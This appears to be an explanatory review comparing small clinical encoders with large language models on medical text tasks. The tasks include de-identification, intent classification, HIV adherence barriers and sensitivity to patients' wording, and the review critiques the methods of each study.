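Medical pretraining can make a large difference when the encoder stays frozen. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025), a logistic regression used frozen vectors of intensive care notes to predict deaths. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.420 with Clinical ModernBERT and 0.239 with plain ModernBERT. Fine-tuning raised the clinical version to 0.526. A simple convolutional network trained directly on the notes, another low-compute option, scored 0.450, higher than the frozen medical encoder.

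The advantage of medical pretraining also disappears on some tasks. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), vectors from BioClinical ModernBERT scored 0.792 on the same measure, and those from a small general-purpose model, EmbeddingGemma-300M, scored 0.786. The standard deviation was about 0.08, so the two performed about equally well. A general-purpose model with 8 billion weights did worse than smaller models.

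### Removing names from notes

Many comparisons between encoders and language models give the encoder thousands of labels and the language model none. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) lets readers see how much those labels matter. It tests models on finding names, dates and other identifying details in MIMIC-III discharge summaries.

| Model | Labelled notes from this collection | Precision | Recall | Words per second |
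|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,446 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,528 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 423 |
| Public ClinicalBERT model, fine-tuned on i2b2 notes | none | 0.91 | 0.94 | 3,333 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 5, to develop the prompt | 0.75 | 0.97 | 10 |

With local labels, encoders were more accurate than the language models and much faster. Without them, the public encoder missed about 6% of the identifying details and Llama 70B about 3%. Llama therefore protected privacy better, but a quarter of what it marked was not identifying, and removing that text makes the notes less useful.

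The scores of 0.99 are probably somewhat too high for real notes. MIMIC-III has its identifying details removed, so the researchers used a single piece of software to fill the gaps with invented details in both the training and test notes. A model could learn that software's formats. When the researchers inserted names and other details typical of other languages, such as Mandarin and Hindi, performance dropped substantially. Small models fine-tuned on a limited number of such examples then did better than the larger models, which is evidence that size alone would not solve the problem.

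Larger models have a clear advantage on some tasks. LLaMA did better than BERT on the Japanese progress notes, and the gap is wider for assigning diagnosis codes. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025), BERT had an F-score of 0.421 on later records from the hospital that supplied the training data, compared with 0.754 for BioMistral, a medical language model. BERT had the highest precision of any model but missed most of the codes. The original test set showed the same pattern, so the gap is due more to the task than to any change of setting.

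### Patients' requests to an internet hospital

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, labelled 4,814 inquiries that patients wrote online to a hospital in Guangdong, China, with one of eight purposes, such as renewing a prescription or asking about a test result. They fine-tuned MacBERT, a Chinese encoder with about 100 million weights, and tested it, without retraining, on 497 inquiries from Haodf, a national consultation website. They gave the two language models, each with 7 billion weights, instructions but no examples.

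| Model | Weighted F1, own hospital | Weighted F1, Haodf |
|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (medical), prompted | 0.595 | 0.390 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for Haodf, 0.578 for MacBERT and 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II. The 0.190 is probably a mistake, because it falls outside the reported confidence interval for HuatuoGPT-II, 0.349 to 0.431.

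Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without task training are brittle when the platform changes. But neither language model had trained on the hospital's inquiries, so Haodf's inquiries were no further from their training than the hospital's were. The models' loss of about 20 points suggests that the Haodf inquiries were harder to sort into these categories. Weighted F1 also depends on how common each purpose is. MacBERT recognised 169 of 180 prescription renewals at its own hospital, but Haodf's users more often seek a first consultation. Part of MacBERT's 10-point loss may therefore come from a harder mix of requests.

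The comparison does show that a small encoder can keep a lead over prompted 7B models on another platform when the label definitions stay the same. The categories follow one hospital's way of routing patients, which a model learns better from thousands of labelled examples than from a short instruction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the language models, so the lead may come from the labelled training data rather than the type of model. MacBERT often confused overlapping categories, and labelled 32% of rehabilitation questions as follow-up requests.

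### Messages about HIV treatment

Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, compared how well general and medical models identify what stops people from taking their HIV medication. Their 13,780 sentences came from a chatbot's training text, its users' conversations and 27 research interviews. Each was labelled with one of seven barriers, such as side effects or cost, or with none. The external test had 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec organisation's question service, most of them translated from French.

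| Model | Weights | Macro F1, familiar sources | Macro F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| BioBERT | 110 million | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 110 million | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Flan-T5-base | 248 million | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Clinical-T5-base | 248 million | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted with five examples | not public | not reported | 0.62 |

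Flan-T5 is a general text-generating model that the researchers adapted for classification. BERT had the highest score on familiar sources, but its score fell by 0.21 on new ones, while Flan-T5-xl's fell by 0.12. A team that chose a model by its score on familiar sources would have picked BERT, which did worse than Flan-T5-xl on new messages.

The starting scores are probably too high because Ma and colleagues split the data at random by sentence. The 27 interviews supplied 45% of the sentences, so sentences from the same person must have been in both the training and the test set. Some of BERT's drop in score may come from this overlap.

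Larger Flan-T5 models generally did better on the new sources, with scores of 0.56 for the smallest, 0.68 for both middle sizes and 0.71 for the largest. But the largest was not the best at the study's second task, rating how likely someone was to miss doses. The best score on that task was 0.80 on familiar sources and 0.57 on new ones. The two annotators also agreed less on those ratings (a kappa of 0.71, against 0.83 for barriers), so unreliable labels may explain part of the drop.

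General models scored higher than medical ones on the familiar sentences, which makes sense because that text is closer to everyday conversation than to clinical notes. On new sources, the three BERT-type models were effectively tied, with scores within 0.02 of one another and intervals extending about 0.03 either way. Ma and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 even for differences of 0.01, but they calculated them by comparing 300 resampled scores for each model. Taking more resamples makes such p-values smaller without adding any information about new sentences. The gap of 0.10 or more between Flan-T5 and Clinical-T5 is more convincing, although Flan-T5's extra training on following instructions could account for some of it.

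GPT-4.1 and BERT were also effectively tied on the new sources. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Neither approach was stable when wording changed. Inserting a description such as "Asian woman" into sentences about barriers changed 19% of Flan-T5-xl's answers and 18% of GPT-4.1's. Flan-T5-xl mostly switched to social barriers, while GPT-4.1 most often switched to no barrier at all, which could leave a patient without help.

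### Do language models depend on how patients talk?

Two studies from 2026 rewrote medical cases in several styles, tried to keep the facts fixed, and asked language models for answers. The studies reached opposite conclusions.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, July 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 American medical exam questions in three ways. One retelling used a clinician's wording. The other two were first-person accounts, one shaped by money and work problems and the other by family, tradition and bodily metaphors. All 12 models tested did worse on the first-person accounts. In one case, a patient with a type of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Given the clinical wording, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis, but given the patient's wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, whose typical signs include the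 hallucinations the patient had denied.

In November, Xia rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six registers, including anxious, dialectal and low-education versions. Each model diagnosed every version three times in both Chinese and English.

| | Singh and colleagues, July | Xia, November |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 exam questions | 400 hospital cases covering 35 common conditions |
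| Models | 12 open models, 3 to 24 billion weights | 5 frontier models, with 3 weaker ones reported separately |
| Accuracy with clinical wording | 64% on average | above 90% for every frontier model |
| Typical length | 117 words in clinical wording, 261 and 301 in patients' | 116 Chinese characters in neutral wording, 114 to 191 in the others |
| Details given separately | none | age band, sex, hospital department and type of visit |
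| Effect of wording | 9.6 points lower | under 3 points between registers |

A highly accurate model can be sensitive to wording and still lose only a few points. Suppose that patients' wording multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every model. In the July study, accuracy fell from 63.5% to about 53.9%, which multiplies the odds by 0.67. The same factor would lower a model's accuracy from 98% to 97%, or from 93% to 90%. The three most accurate frontier models could therefore be as sensitive as the open models and still vary by less than 3 points. The other two, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, would lose about 3 points, and only their confidence intervals extended beyond Xia's equivalence margin.

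Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Xia's three weaker models also varied little across registers. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion weights, scored between 54% and 58% in every register. In the July study, an earlier 4-billion-weight MedGemma scored 15 points lower on the worse of the two patient voices. Xia left the weaker models out of the main analysis because their answers changed so much between identical runs. MedGemma 1.5 gave the same diagnosis all three times in only 18% of cases. But run-to-run noise would not hide a 15-point drop in an average over 400 cases, so the two tests must differ in how hard the rewrites make the task.

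The July rewrites changed far more. They were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, about half did not give the patient's age in figures, and most added a clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues tested each of these differences separately as an explanation for the loss. The loss was the same for longer and shorter retellings and did not grow with the amount of added detail. It was still 8.5 points when both patient versions stated the age. In the 84 cases where the retelling happened to include the whole original question word for word, the loss was 6.8 points.

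Those checks make it unlikely that length, missing facts or added details are the only cause. Two other differences remain possible causes. The researchers generated the clinical versions at a low temperature, which limits randomness, and the patient versions at a high one. Most retellings also reworded the exam question itself, so the models sometimes had to work out what the question was. The researchers therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings. Three doctors found no missing facts in a sample of 300 retellings. They gave the two patient voices average realism scores of 4.6 and 4.2 out of 5, but agreed poorly on those scores, and no sociolinguists or members of the communities concerned checked the voices.

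Xia's design made the task easier in other ways. The cases were common conditions with typical symptoms, and the hospital department alone rules out many diagnoses. A patient's message may not include that information. Xia limits the conclusion to complete records submitted all at once, and cites earlier work in which patients' style did change the advice of a system that conversed with them. In a conversation, the wording can affect which question the system asks next. The scoring was also lenient, because an English answer counted as correct if it shared 60% of its words with the reference diagnosis. Xia does not say who or what wrote the rewrites.

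In these two studies, strong models handled changes of register well when given complete records of common illnesses. Open models small enough for a hospital to run itself can lose about ten points on long personal accounts of harder cases. Neither study shows how the strongest models would do on those accounts.

Singh and colleagues also halved the loss by having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone. Telling the models to ignore the patient's style removed only 14% of the loss. A hospital could try the same rewriting step before passing messages to an encoder trained on notes, though the study did not test this. However, about a third of the summaries based on patients' accounts included an age the patient had not given, and between a fifth and a third included an invented test result, vital sign or dose.

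### Classifiers built on a language model's activations

Some systems keep the language model fixed and train a small linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. This resembles training only the last layer of a frozen encoder. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights to predict whether an answer to a medical question was correct. When trained and tested on textbook wording, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.775.

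The probes' AUC fell by about 0.10 when the same questions were reworded as patient questions, clinical notes or casual posts, with the largest loss on clinical notes. It fell by only 0.03 on new specialties. On questions from two other exam collections it fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and the larger drop brought the probes close to chance. Encoders showed a similar pattern, in which a change of specialty within similar sources often reduced performance less than a change in the type of text.

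The register loss is uncertain because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each register. Other ways of choosing a layer gave losses between 0.08 and 0.16. Training on a mix of registers recovered about 0.06 of the AUC on the three unfamiliar registers. For the two largest models, asking the model whether the answer was correct worked about as well as the probe overall and lost less across registers (0.06). A classifier fitted to one register can therefore add to the loss, even on top of a general model. All the test questions were in exam format, so these numbers may not apply to free conversation.

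### When a small encoder is still a reasonable choice

An encoder makes most sense when a hospital has a large volume of text, one fixed task and labelled examples from the setting where it will use the model. De-identification is a good example. At the speeds Zambare and colleagues measured, BERT would process a million discharge summaries in about eight days on one graphics processor, while Llama 70B would take about four years on two. Better software would narrow that gap, but probably not close it. The difference matters less for a clinic with a few hundred messages a day. Small models also use less energy. Ma and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 uses nearly 30 times as much per answer as Flan-T5-xl.

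If privacy rules keep text inside the hospital, the choice is between an encoder and an open model that runs on the hospital's own computers. The evidence that register barely affects language models comes from frontier models, so a hospital can't assume it applies to a small open model. It would have to test that model on its own patients' messages, just as it would an encoder.

Without labels from the new setting, an encoder trained elsewhere is hard to justify if a strong language model is available. The language model doesn't need a training corpus, so a team can use the few labels it collects for testing. If the team later has a thousand or more labels, fine-tuning an encoder becomes a serious alternative, especially for local categories that are hard to describe in instructions. The team could also fine-tune a language model on those labels, but that brings back the risk of learning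 shortcuts from the corpus.
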